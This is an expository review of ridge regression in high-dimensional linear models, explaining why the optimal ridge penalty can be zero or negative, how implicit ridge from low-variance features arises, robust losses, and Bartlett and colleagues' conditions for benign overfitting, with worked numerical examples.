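# Negative regularisation and benign overfitting in high-dimensional regression, with quadratic and other losses

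## Ridge regression, exact fits and the meaning of a negative penalty

Ridge regression fits a linear model to data by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Statisticians have usually used a positive weight on that penalty since Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed the method in 1970, and the definition in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still excludes negative values. But when a model has many more features than observations, the best weight can be negative. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020), a simulation with 64 observations and 1,000 features had the lowest prediction error at a weight of −150. A negative weight rewards large coefficients, which looks like the opposite of what a model with too many parameters needs.

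### The linear model and its errors

The data consist of n observations. Observation i has a vector xᵢ of p features and a numerical label yᵢ, and the linear model assumes

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The feature vectors form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. The ratio γ = p/n measures the size of the model against the size of the data. Above one, the model is overparameterised: it has more coefficients than there are observations to pin them down.

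An estimate β̂ leaves a residual rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂ on each observation. The training error is the average of the squared residuals. The test error is the expected squared error on a fresh pair (x, y) from the same source. Even the true β has a test error of σ², because nobody can predict the noise, so the more useful number is the excess risk, the test error minus the lowest test error any linear model can reach. For features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ it equals

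(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β).

The matrix Σ weights each mistake in the coefficients by the variance of the features in the direction of that mistake, so even a large mistake adds almost nothing to the prediction error if the features barely vary in that direction.

The expected excess risk is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The squared bias is the squared difference, weighted by Σ, between β and the average of the estimates we would get by redrawing the noise many times with X fixed. The variance comes from the scatter of those estimates around their average. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses this split throughout.

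### Ridge regression as shrinkage

The ridge estimator minimises

½ Σᵢ rᵢ² + (λ/2)‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is the ridge penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = λβ, and solving for β gives

β̂(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Authors scale λ differently. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues divide the sum of squares by n, as do Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, so λ in this formula equals n times theirs.

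Part of the original motive was numerical. If some features nearly duplicate others, XᵀX has eigenvalues close to zero and inverting it is hopeless; as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains, the extra term raises every eigenvalue by λ and the trouble goes away. What this does to the estimate becomes visible through the singular value decomposition, which writes X as a sum of terms sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. The vⱼ are perpendicular unit directions in the space of features, the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per observation, and sⱼ² measures how much the training inputs vary along vⱼ. In these terms

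β̂(λ) = Σⱼ [sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)] · (uⱼᵀy / sⱼ) · vⱼ.

The middle bracket, uⱼᵀy/sⱼ, is the coefficient that least squares gives with no penalty. Ridge multiplies it by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, a direction with s² = 1,000 keeps 99 per cent of its least-squares coefficient, a direction with s² = 10 keeps half, and a direction with s² = 0.1 keeps about 1 per cent.

When n exceeds p and no feature is redundant, ridge regression shrinks the expected coefficient along vⱼ by a fraction λ/(sⱼ² + λ) of its true value, and the variance of the estimated coefficient is σ²sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)². At λ = 0 the bias is zero and the variance is σ²/sⱼ², which is large when sⱼ is small. Raising λ from zero adds some bias but lowers the variance, mostly in the directions with small sⱼ.

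### Exact fits

When p exceeds n, the equations Xβ = y generally have infinitely many solutions. Each solution is an interpolator, meaning that its predictions match every training label exactly, including its noise.

The row space helps to sort these solutions. It is the set of all combinations of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and it has only n dimensions out of p. Any coefficient vector splits into a part inside the row space and a part w perpendicular to it, and since Xw = 0, the second part changes no training prediction. The data carry no information about w. All interpolators share the same row-space part and differ only in w, so by Pythagoras the one with the smallest norm has w = 0. This is the minimum-norm interpolator,

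β̂(0) = XᵀK⁻¹y, with K = XXᵀ,

where K is the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. Ridge regression leads to the same place. As λ falls to zero from above, the factor s²/(s² + λ) rises to one in every direction with s > 0, while the directions with s = 0 have a coefficient of zero at every positive λ and keep it in the limit. For this reason many authors call the minimum-norm interpolator "ridgeless" regression.

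Gradient descent without a penalty also finds the minimum-norm interpolator. It starts at β = 0 and repeats the step β ← β + tXᵀ(y − Xβ). Every step adds a combination of the training inputs, so β stays in their row space. If t is at most one over the largest sⱼ², β converges to the only least-squares solution in the row space, which is the minimum-norm interpolator. After k steps, the coefficient along vⱼ is 1 − (1 − tsⱼ²)ᵏ times its final value. Coefficients along directions with large sⱼ therefore converge first, and stopping early gives a near-interpolator, a model with a small but non-zero training error. Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting point that lies outside the row space, so the starting point affects the solution. Kobak and colleagues note that a start close to zero may still end close enough to the minimum-norm solution to work well.

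An interpolator of noisy labels absorbs all the noise into its coefficients, so it is traditionally expected to predict badly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) examines when it predicts well instead. Overfitting is benign if the interpolator's excess risk tends to zero as the sample grows, even though the labels are noisy; *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) describes this definition as standard. Roughly, this requires many low-variance directions that can absorb the noise without harming predictions.

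Besides fitting noise, the interpolator is biased. Its average over the noise is the projection of β onto the row space, so it loses the part of β outside that space. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show that the row space captures on average a share n/p of the squared length of β, which leaves a squared bias of ‖β‖²(1 − n/p). With ten features per observation, the squared bias is nine tenths of ‖β‖². Exact fits can do well only on data with more structure, where β lies largely along a few directions of high variance.

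### What a negative penalty does

When the penalty is negative, λ = −ν with ν > 0, the factor becomes s²/(s² − ν), which is greater than one as long as ν is smaller than s². The estimator then expands the least-squares coefficients instead of shrinking them. It expands them most in the weakest directions, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*.

A negative penalty is a bad idea when there are more observations than features. Least squares is already unbiased there, so moving λ below zero introduces bias and raises the variance in every direction. If new data follow the same β, the estimate gets worse at every new point. On such data, a negative penalty can therefore help only when p > n, where the interpolator itself is biased.

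The bias can take the form of too much shrinkage. Suppose that β lies along a single direction v of high variance, the head, and that the remaining features form a tail of many directions with low variance. The tail parts of two different observations are then nearly perpendicular, so the tail adds to K a matrix close to cI, where c is the sum of the tail variances. With h = Xv, the matrix K is close to hhᵀ + cI, which is exactly the matrix that ridge regression on the head feature alone, with penalty c, would invert. The interpolator therefore keeps only about ‖h‖²/(‖h‖² + c) of the true coefficient along v, even though no explicit penalty is applied. This effect is the implicit ridge. An explicit λ adds to c, so a negative λ cancels part of it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) similarly explains that if noisy features have already shrunk the estimate too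 much, it makes sense to shrink it less, which can mean using a negative penalty.

In the simulation with 64 observations and 1,000 features, every pair of features has the same weak positive correlation and all the coefficients are equal, so β lies exactly along the one direction of high variance. That direction has variance 101 and the others have variance 1, which makes ‖h‖² about 6,500 and c about 1,000. By the formula above, the interpolator keeps roughly 87 per cent of the signal. A penalty of −150 raises this only to roughly 88 per cent. The optimal penalty is well short of cancelling c because a more negative penalty also magnifies the fitted noise.

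There is a catch in the definition. With p > n and a negative penalty, the ridge objective has no minimum. Take any coefficient vector in the row space and add to it a multiple a of some w with Xw = 0. The squared errors stay as they were, while the penalty term changes by −(ν/2)a²‖w‖², which falls without limit as a grows. This happens for every ν > 0, however small. The formula still has a value, though, and the standard move is to take the formula as the definition:

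β̂(λ) = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

For positive λ this agrees with the earlier expression, and for negative λ it always gives a vector in the row space. Any point where the gradient of the penalised objective vanishes satisfies Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = λβ, so for λ ≠ 0 it must lie in the row space. If ν is below the smallest non-zero s², the objective restricted to the row space is strictly convex and the formula gives its minimum. In the full space the same point is a saddle, a minimum along the row space and a maximum along the directions orthogonal to it. Patil and colleagues reach the same estimator through the dual problem, which has one unknown per observation rather than one per feature and stays strictly convex over the same range of λ.

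The range ends at a pole, where ν equals the smallest non-zero s². As ν approaches this value, the denominator s² − ν goes to zero and the coefficient along that direction grows without bound. Past the pole the factor turns negative, so the estimate along that direction has the wrong sign. The pole's location depends on the training set, not just on the distribution it was drawn from. Kobak and colleagues drew 100 training sets of 64 handwritten digits, turned each image into 2,000 random features, and found a smallest s² under 100 in 20 of the sets, the lowest being 40. The average error over those 20 sets had several diverging peaks between λ = −100 and λ = 0. The simulation with 1,000 features leaves more room for a negative penalty. A standard random-matrix estimate, (√p − √n)², puts the smallest s² near 560, so at λ = −150 the expansion factors run from about 1.02 in the strongest direction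 to about 1.4 in the weakest.

### Losses other than the square

Squaring the residuals simplifies the algebra but makes the fit sensitive to outliers, since a residual ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Saleh and Saleh (2022), in *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with yearly counts of telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973, where six of the 24 values are outliers because the method of measurement changed. Least squares gives a slope of 0.504, while two more robust losses, log-cosh and Huber, give 0.173 and 0.143.

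A general loss replaces r²/2 with another function ℓ(r) that is smallest when the residual r is zero, so the objective becomes Σᵢ ℓ(rᵢ) + (λ/2)‖β‖². Statisticians call the minimiser an M-estimator. *Weighted Randomized Kaczmarz for Sparsely Corrupted Linear Systems* (2026) lists the absolute, Huber and Tukey losses as common choices for robust regression, and log-cosh is popular in machine learning.

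| Loss | ℓ(r) | Slope ℓ′(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Square | r²/2 | r |
| Absolute | ∣r∣ | +1 or −1, the sign of r |
| Huber, cutoff δ | r²/2 if ∣r∣ ≤ δ, otherwise δ(∣r∣ − δ/2) | r, capped at ±δ |
| Log-cosh | log(cosh r) | tanh r |
| Tukey, cutoff κ | (κ²/6)[1 − (1 − r²/κ²)³] if ∣r∣ ≤ κ, otherwise κ²/6 | r(1 − r²/κ²)² if ∣r∣ ≤ κ, otherwise 0 |

The slope of the loss shows how hard one observation can pull on the fit. For the square loss the pull has no limit. The absolute loss gives every observation the same pull, which ties the fit to the median of the labels rather than the mean, but it has a kink at zero. Huber's loss is quadratic in the middle and linear outside. Log-cosh is similar, close to r²/2 for small residuals and to ∣r∣ − log 2 for large ones, but its second derivative is continuous where Huber's jumps. Tukey's loss, in the form used in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical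 risk minimization* (2026), is flat for residuals larger than κ, so it ignores those observations. It is not convex, so the objective may have several local minima. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, add a small cubic term beyond the cutoff because their theorem requires a loss that keeps growing.

When an exact fit exists, all five losses give the same minimum-norm interpolator in the limit as λ falls to zero. Each loss is zero at zero residual and positive elsewhere, so the minimum-norm interpolator has an objective value of (λ/2)‖β̂(0)‖². For any λ > 0 the minimiser's objective is no larger, so its norm cannot exceed that of the interpolator, and its total loss must vanish as λ does. The choice of loss matters only when λ is nonzero or when the loss is used to measure test error.

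A negative penalty rewards large coefficients. The square loss grows as fast as this reward, so the penalised objective can still have a global minimum within the row space. The absolute, Huber and log-cosh losses grow only linearly and Tukey's loss levels off, so with any of these the objective falls without limit even within the row space. At best it has a local minimum. Vilucchio and colleagues find one for convex losses with linear growth, down to a critical negative penalty.

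This raises the questions of when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well despite the noise it has fitted, when its main fault is shrinking too much, and which features of the data decide whether the best λ is positive or negative. Practitioners also need a way to find a good negative penalty from the training data alone, without reaching the pole. For Huber, absolute or Tukey losses, which have no closed formula to extend below zero, it is not obvious how much of the square-loss theory carries over, or whether a nearly exact fit does better than an exact one.

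## From a penalty that always helps to one that can hurt, 1970 to 2020

### The 1970 theorem

The preference for a positive penalty rests on habit and on a proof. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that if X has rank p, which requires at least as many observations as features, some positive λ always gives a smaller expected error than λ = 0. They had in mind data from chemistry and engineering in which features nearly duplicate one another, so least squares returns coefficients that are far too large and make no physical sense.

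Their measure of error is the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients. Let bⱼ = vⱼᵀβ be the true coefficient along the direction vⱼ. Then

E‖β̂(λ) − β‖² = Σⱼ σ²sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)² + Σⱼ λ²bⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)²,

a variance plus a squared bias. The derivative with respect to λ is

2 Σⱼ sⱼ² (λbⱼ² − σ²) / (sⱼ² + λ)³.

Every term in the derivative of the error is negative when λ is below σ² divided by the largest bⱼ², so the error falls as λ rises from 0 to that value. Near λ = 0, the penalty lowers the variance by about 2λσ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ⁴ and adds a squared bias proportional to only λ², so a small enough penalty reduces the error.

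The gain can be large. In a direction with s² = 0.1, a true coefficient of 1 and a noise variance of 1, least squares has an expected squared error of 10, and ridge with λ = 1 reduces it to about 0.91. If s² is 100 instead, the same penalty reduces the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The theorem shows that a good penalty exists, but its size depends on β and σ², which the analyst does not know. Hoerl and Kennard accepted that no automatic rule could pick it, and advised plotting the coefficients against λ to see where they stabilise.

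The theorem concerns error in the coefficients, but the same argument applies to prediction error. With full rank, the bias is zero at λ = 0 for any feature covariance Σ, so the squared bias again has zero slope there while the variance is decreasing.

With more features than observations this breaks down, because the minimum-norm interpolator is already biased. As before, split β into its row-space part b and the perpendicular part w. The estimate lies in the row space, so write e = β̂(λ) − b for its error there. The excess risk is then

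eᵀΣe − 2wᵀΣe + wᵀΣw.

The last term does not depend on λ. The average of e over the noise is zero at λ = 0, so the first term behaves as in the 1970 theorem and falls as λ rises from zero. But for positive λ the average of e is −λ Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ), which makes the average of the cross term

2λ Σⱼ bⱼ (wᵀΣvⱼ) / (sⱼ² + λ).

This grows in proportion to λ when λ is near zero. If the sum is positive, a penalty has both a harmful and a helpful first-order effect, and either may be larger. The harmful effect arises when the features along w are correlated with those along b. The row-space part of the estimate then partly makes up for the missing w, and shrinking it removes that help.

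### High-dimensional results that pointed the same way

For some time the theory for p > n covered only cases in which the cross term vanishes. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, analysed ridge regression in the proportional regime, where n and p grow together with p/n tending to γ. They allowed almost any feature covariance but assumed that the coefficients are random, uncorrelated with each other, with mean zero and equal variance. Let r² be the expected squared length of β, so that each coefficient has variance r²/p. In the scaling used here, the best penalty is

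λ* = pσ²/r².

The optimal penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of a single coefficient, so it is always positive and does not depend on Σ. Dobriban and Wager set the noise variance to 1 and multiply λ by n inside the estimator, so their formula is γ/r².

Hoerl and Kennard had already observed that a ridge estimate is the Bayesian posterior mean when the coefficients have a normal prior with variance σ²/λ. If the coefficients are Gaussian with variance r²/p, the matching penalty is λ*. Ridge with this penalty is then the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error however one weights the directions. In the cross term, the product of b and w averages to zero because randomly oriented coefficients make them uncorrelated. As the signal grows stronger, λ* shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

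Hastie and colleagues reached the same formula from a different assumption. They fixed β, with squared length r², and took uncorrelated features with equal variance. The best penalty is σ²γ/r² in their scaling, which is again pσ²/r² here. The cross term is zero for every β because Σ is the identity matrix and w and e are perpendicular.

Their formulas show how much a well-chosen penalty reduces excess risk. When r² = 5 and σ² = 1, with two features per observation, the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 3.5, and the best ridge estimate has 3.11. With ten features per observation, the figures are 4.61 and 4.59. Predicting zero gives 5, so at that ratio both methods recover little of the signal and the penalty hardly matters. Hastie and colleagues concluded that the interpolator is never the best point on the ridge path when β has no special relation to the high-variance directions.

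These results, which seemed to extend the 1970 theorem to p > n, rely on the strong assumption that the coefficient vector is equally likely to point in any direction. In many real data sets, a few directions account for most of the variation in the features and also tend to predict the label.

### Negative values before 2018

A few statisticians had already allowed negative ridge parameters, for other reasons. Hua and Gunst (1983), in *Generalized ridge regression*, extended a version of the method in which each direction has its own penalty. They showed that several biased estimators, including those from variable-selection procedures, are ridge estimators whose parameters depend on the data and may be negative. This is possible because multiplying the least-squares coefficient along vⱼ by a factor f is the same as using the penalty sⱼ²(1/f − 1), which is negative when f exceeds one.

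Björkström and Sundberg (1999), in *A Generalized View on Continuum Regression*, reached negative penalties differently, through continuum regression, which builds a single combined predictor by trading off its correlation with the label against its variance. They proved that any rule of this kind gives a predictor proportional to a ridge predictor. Sundberg (2002), in *Continuum Regression*, explains that a penalty of zero corresponds to least squares and an infinite one to partial least squares. As the penalty approaches minus the largest sⱼ² from below, the result is regression on the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most.

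Unlike the small negative penalties described earlier, those negative values lie beyond all the poles, where the method favours the strongest directions. These papers showed that a negative ridge parameter can be meaningful, but they did not address whether it predicts best when p exceeds n.

### Rat livers and correlated features

That question came out of a discussion on Stack Exchange. In February 2018 Dmitry Kobak posted *Is ridge regression useless in high dimensions?* He was puzzled by a simulation in which the unpenalised fit had large, erratic coefficients with 100 features but behaved well with 1,000. Jonathan Lomond and Benoit Sanchez answered, and the three released a preprint in May 2018. The journal version followed in 2020.

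The motivating data set contains the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, and ten clinical chemistry values as the responses to predict. Kobak and colleagues standardised all variables and used ten-fold cross-validation to estimate the prediction error for a range of positive penalties. With 50 randomly chosen genes, each response had a clear best penalty above zero, and models with much smaller penalties overfitted. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten responses had their lowest error at the smallest penalty tried. Four others had their lowest error at an intermediate penalty, but the error at penalties near zero was almost as low.

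This is good evidence that a positive penalty may bring no benefit on real data. It is not evidence that a negative penalty would help, because all the penalties tried were positive. The cross-validated minimum is also uncertain with 64 animals.

To find out what could produce such curves, Kobak and colleagues turned to the simulation with correlated features introduced earlier. They kept n = 64 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and varied p:

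- At p = 50, 75 and 150 the error had a clear minimum at a positive λ.
- From about p = 600 the best λ was negative.
- At p = 1,000 it had reached the −150 quoted earlier.

The error of the unpenalised fit was close to the best possible at p = 10, became very large near p = 64, and fell again as p grew. Without correlation between features, the best penalty was p/10 for every sample size, as the formula pσ²/r² predicts. With correlation, the best penalty became negative at a large enough p for every sample size tested, and this happened at a larger p when n was larger.

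The simulation does not contradict Dobriban and Wager's theorem, because the simulated coefficient vector has a fixed direction, the one with the highest variance. Kobak and colleagues concede that perfect alignment cannot occur in practice, but argue that partial alignment is common, since regression on the leading principal components alone works well on many data sets with p much larger than n.

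### Tiny features as a ridge penalty

They explained this by an implicit ridge penalty and proved an exact version of the result. For any data set X, y and any λ > 0, suppose we add q random features, all independent with mean zero and variance λ/q, and compute the minimum-norm interpolator on the enlarged data. As q tends to infinity, its coefficients on the original features converge to the ridge estimate β̂(λ), and its predictions converge to the ridge predictions.

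The proof takes three steps. Let Z be the n × q matrix of added features.

1. The inner products between enlarged training inputs form the matrix K + ZZᵀ. Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of q squares with mean λ/q, and each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products with mean zero. By the law of large numbers ZZᵀ tends to λI.
2. The minimum-norm interpolator on the enlarged data has coefficients Xᵀ(K + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y on the original features. These tend to Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which is β̂(λ).
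3. A new point has its own added features z, and they contribute zᵀZᵀ(K + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y to the prediction. Each entry of zᵀZᵀ is a sum of q products with mean zero, so this contribution vanishes.

The enlarged model still fits every training label exactly. On the training points the added features contribute ZZᵀ(K + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y, which tends to λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, the residual that ridge regression leaves. The tiny features therefore fit whatever ridge would have left unexplained, but what they fit has no effect on new data, so an interpolator can be harmless. How many such directions real data need depends on effective ranks, which count the tail directions that share the variance evenly.

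Kobak and colleagues tested the theorem on their simulation with p = 50, where the best ordinary penalty was 31. They first added random features with a total variance of 31. The error rose as the total number of features approached 64, then fell, and with about 200 added features it was very close to that of the best ridge estimate. Next they gave every added feature a variance of 1, so that the implicit penalty grew with the number of added features. The best explicit penalty crossed zero at about the number of added features that minimised the error. Beyond that number it was negative, because the added features alone shrank the estimate too much.

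*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* objects that nobody adds features with variance λ/q in practice. The usual step of rescaling all features to unit variance would also undo the construction. The paper's experiments add irrelevant features with the same variance as the useful ones, all uncorrelated, and the best penalty stays positive. This fits the theory, because Σ is then the identity. In the simulation of Kobak and colleagues, the signal direction has a variance of 6 even at p = 50, against 1 for each added feature. The best penalty can be negative only if the data have low-variance directions, which can exist even when every feature has unit variance, as in the liver data.

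Extra rows can have the same effect as extra columns. Suppose the training set has m extra observations whose features are independent with unit variance and whose labels are all zero. They add roughly mI to XᵀX, so least squares on the enlarged data behaves like ridge regression with a penalty of m. The same 2024 paper shows that the best explicit penalty can then be negative even with few features and many observations. Hoerl and Kennard's theorem does not apply, because the added rows do not follow the linear model and make least squares biased.

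### One observation worked through

The smallest case needs one observation. It has one signal feature, equal to 1, whose true coefficient is also 1, and many tiny features that have no effect on the label and whose squares sum to t. The label is y = 1 + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The matrix K is now the single number 1 + t, and the ridge formula gives the signal feature the coefficient

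y / (1 + t + λ).

Tiny features and explicit penalty enter only through their sum. Consider a new point whose signal feature is also 1. Its own tiny features are unrelated to those of the training point, so they contribute almost nothing, and the prediction is close to the coefficient itself. The correct value is 1. With u = 1/(1 + t + λ), the expected squared error is

(1 − u)² + σ²u².

It is smallest at u = 1/(1 + σ²), which means that 1 + t + λ = 1 + σ², or

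λ = σ² − t.

The best penalty is the noise variance minus the shrinkage that the tiny features already supply. For t = 0.5 the errors are:

| Noise variance σ² | Error at λ = −0.5 | Error at λ = 0 | Error at λ = 0.5 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.111 | 0.250 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Without noise, the interpolator predicts 2/3 where the answer is 1, a squared error of 0.111. A penalty of −0.5 corrects this by cancelling the shrinkage from the tiny features. When the noise variance is 1, the tiny features do not shrink the estimate enough, so a positive penalty helps. When it is 0.5, the interpolator is the best ridge estimate, even though it fits a noisy label exactly.

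Setting t = 0 gives λ = σ², which is positive whenever there is noise, consistent with the 1970 theorem. The best penalty is always at least 1 above the pole at λ = −(1 + t).

### Where the sign changes in the simulation

Kobak and colleagues also calculated the slope of the expected error at λ = 0. If it is positive, no small positive penalty can help, and a slightly negative one does better. In the simulation the covariance is Σ = I + cββᵀ, with c chosen so that c‖β‖² = 0.1p. Write P₁ and P₂ for the averages of Σⱼ bⱼ²/sⱼ² and Σⱼ bⱼ²/sⱼ⁴ over training sets. The slope is

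2c P₁‖w‖² − 2σ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ⁴ − 2cσ² P₂,

where ‖w‖² and the middle sum also stand for averages. The positive term is the cross term found above, the cost of shrinking the part of the signal that the training data do reveal. The two negative terms are the reduction in variance.

With n fixed and p growing, every sⱼ² grows in proportion to p. The cost then falls like 1/p and the main variance term like 1/p², so the cost eventually wins. The last term also falls like 1/p, but at the signal-to-noise ratio of the simulation it is about a hundred times smaller than the leading contributions. The approximation of K by hhᵀ plus a multiple of the identity, together with the standard random-matrix formula for the remaining sⱼ², gives rough values for n = 64:

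| Features p | Cost of shrinking, per unit of λ | Gain in variance, per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 |
| 600 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The two balance at about 600 features. Kobak and colleagues averaged over 100 training sets numerically and found that the slope turned positive near the same point.

At 1,000 features, moving λ by one unit from zero changes the excess risk by only about 0.00015 when the noise variance is 1. A penalty of −150 improves only slightly on the interpolator, and Kobak and colleagues note that the advantage of the best ridge estimate over the interpolator becomes very small when p is much larger than n.

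### Handwritten digits

To test on real inputs, Kobak and colleagues used the handwritten digits mentioned earlier, which come from MNIST, a standard collection of images. They multiplied each image's 784 pixel values by a random matrix and took cosines and sines of the results to get the 2,000 features. This construction, known as random Fourier features, approximates a Gaussian kernel method. The model predicted the digit's value, from 0 to 9, as an ordinary number under the square loss. The test set had 10,000 images.

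Among penalties of zero or more, zero was best. With negative values allowed, the average error was lowest at about λ = −80, but that average leaves out the 20 of the 100 training sets whose pole lay between −100 and 0. Averaged over all 100 sets, the error still fell as λ went below zero, but only until λ reached about −35.

Leaving out the 20 sets is partly defensible, because an analyst can compute the smallest sⱼ² from the training inputs alone and choose a penalty that stays clear of the pole. But the figure of −80 describes favourable training sets, and applying it to every set would sometimes give useless predictions. The improvement was also modest, with plotted errors between roughly 4.3 and 4.6 for penalties from −100 to 100. Regressing on the digit's value is a convenient test problem but not a sensible way to recognise digits.

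### Agreement in the proportional regime

Hastie and colleagues later added an aligned case to their analysis. In this model a small number of hidden variables determine the label, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. This noise again acts as an implicit ridge, an idea they trace to Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995. With 20 observations per hidden variable and a little noise in the labels, the best λ tended to zero once p/n was large. This confirms that a positive penalty can be useless in the proportional regime. Their formulas cover only positive penalties and the limit at zero, so they don't show whether a negative penalty would be better still.

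Kobak and colleagues proved their result only for a fixed number of observations n and a growing number of features p. They conjectured that when n and p grow together, the best penalty is exactly zero at a ratio n/p that depends on the strength of correlation. While their article was in press, two manuscripts addressed the question for general covariances and coefficients. One of them, *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020), gives conditions for the sign of the best penalty.

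## When an exact fit to noisy data still predicts well, 2019 to 2026

Kobak and colleagues' explanation of harmless exact fits requires infinitely many low-variance features. Bartlett and colleagues worked out, for any sample size, how many low-variance directions the data need for an exact fit to be harmless, and how evenly the variance must be spread across them.

### Two effective ranks

Write μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … for the eigenvalues of Σ, that is, the variances of the features along its principal directions. Cut the list after position k, so that the first k directions form the head and the rest form the tail. Two effective ranks describe the tail:

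rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ) / μₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ².

Both ranks equal m when m tail directions share the variance equally, and both are close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. In between, rₖ is smaller than Rₖ, because one large eigenvalue is enough to lower it. For one eigenvalue of 1 followed by 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, r₀ is 11 and R₀ is about 120. Moving the large eigenvalue into the head raises both ranks to 10,000.

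Bartlett and colleagues end the head at k*, the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The rule comes from the matrix K = Σᵢ μᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, where zᵢ holds the n training values along direction i, divided by √μᵢ. Each term adds about nμᵢ to K along one random direction in the n-dimensional space of observations. Many small terms together add roughly the same amount in every direction, which produces the implicit ridge c, the sum of the tail eigenvalues.

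A single term with nμᵢ comparable to c would break this approximation. The condition rₖ ≥ bn, which is equivalent to c ≥ b·nμₖ₊₁, rules this out. A direction that violates the condition has enough variance for the data to provide some information about its coefficient, so it belongs in the head.

### The bounds and where their terms come from

The theorem assumes that the standardised values along different directions are independent, and that they and the noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant factor. It holds for every n, and the number of features may be infinite. Write R* for Rₖ at k = k*. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most

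C‖β‖²μ₁ · max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + C log(1/δ) · σ²(k*/n + n/R*),

and its expected value is at least

(σ²/C)(k*/n + n/R*).

Here C is a constant, and δ must not be exponentially small in n. If k* is above that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/C, so interpolation cannot be benign.

The noise term has the same form in both bounds, and a short calculation gives each part. Along a head direction, s² is about nμ, so least squares estimates the coefficient with variance σ²/(nμ). The prediction error weights this variance by μ, so each head direction adds σ²/n to the error. Together, the k* head directions add σ²k*/n, as in ordinary regression with k* coefficients and plenty of data.

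In the tail, the noise vector ε contributes a coefficient of about √μᵢ zᵢᵀε/c along direction i. Its variance is σ²nμᵢ/c², which the prediction error again weights by μᵢ. Summing over the tail gives σ²n Σμᵢ²/c² = σ²n/R*. The fitted noise adds little prediction error when it is spread in small parts over very many directions.

The term with ‖β‖² accounts for the shrinkage of the signal. The ratio r₀/n equals the total variance divided by nμ₁, so it compares the implicit ridge with the strongest direction in the data. Bartlett and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary if β may point in any direction. When r₀ is much larger than n log r₀, every covariance matrix has some β of any given length for which the interpolator fails with probability at least one quarter. The interpolator does better when β is aligned with the strong directions. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026),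 in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, restate the conditions so that they depend on β. The tail must hold a vanishing part of the signal, and c/n times the squared length of the head coefficients must also vanish. The same alignment made negative penalties useful in the simulation of Kobak and colleagues.

The independence assumption fails for the random Fourier features that Kobak and colleagues computed from digit images. Bartlett and colleagues point out that it also fails for the linear approximations of very wide neural networks, so the theorem cannot explain why those networks tolerate noisy labels.

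### Ten thousand small features

Suppose a training set has n = 100 examples, one signal feature with variance 1, and 10,000 tail features with variance 0.001 that have no effect on the label. The tail variances sum to 10, so the implicit ridge is about 10. The signal feature's squared length over the training set, ‖h‖², is about 100, so the interpolator retains about 100/110, or 91 per cent, of the signal coefficient.

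The ranks r₁ and R₁ are both 10,000, and k* = 1 for any b up to 100. Fitting the noise therefore adds n/R* = 1 per cent of σ² in the tail and about 0.8 per cent in the head, where shrinkage reduces the variance below 1/n, or 1 per cent. If the true coefficient is 1 and σ² = 1, the squared bias from losing 9 per cent of the signal is 0.008, and the total excess risk is about 0.026. Predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1. Least squares on the signal feature alone would give about 0.01, but it requires knowing in advance which feature matters.

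The general bound is much looser than this. Its signal term is proportional to √(r₀/n) = 0.33, which is forty times the actual squared bias before multiplying by the constant. Alexander Tsigler and Peter Bartlett later sharpened the signal term and extended the analysis to ridge penalties.

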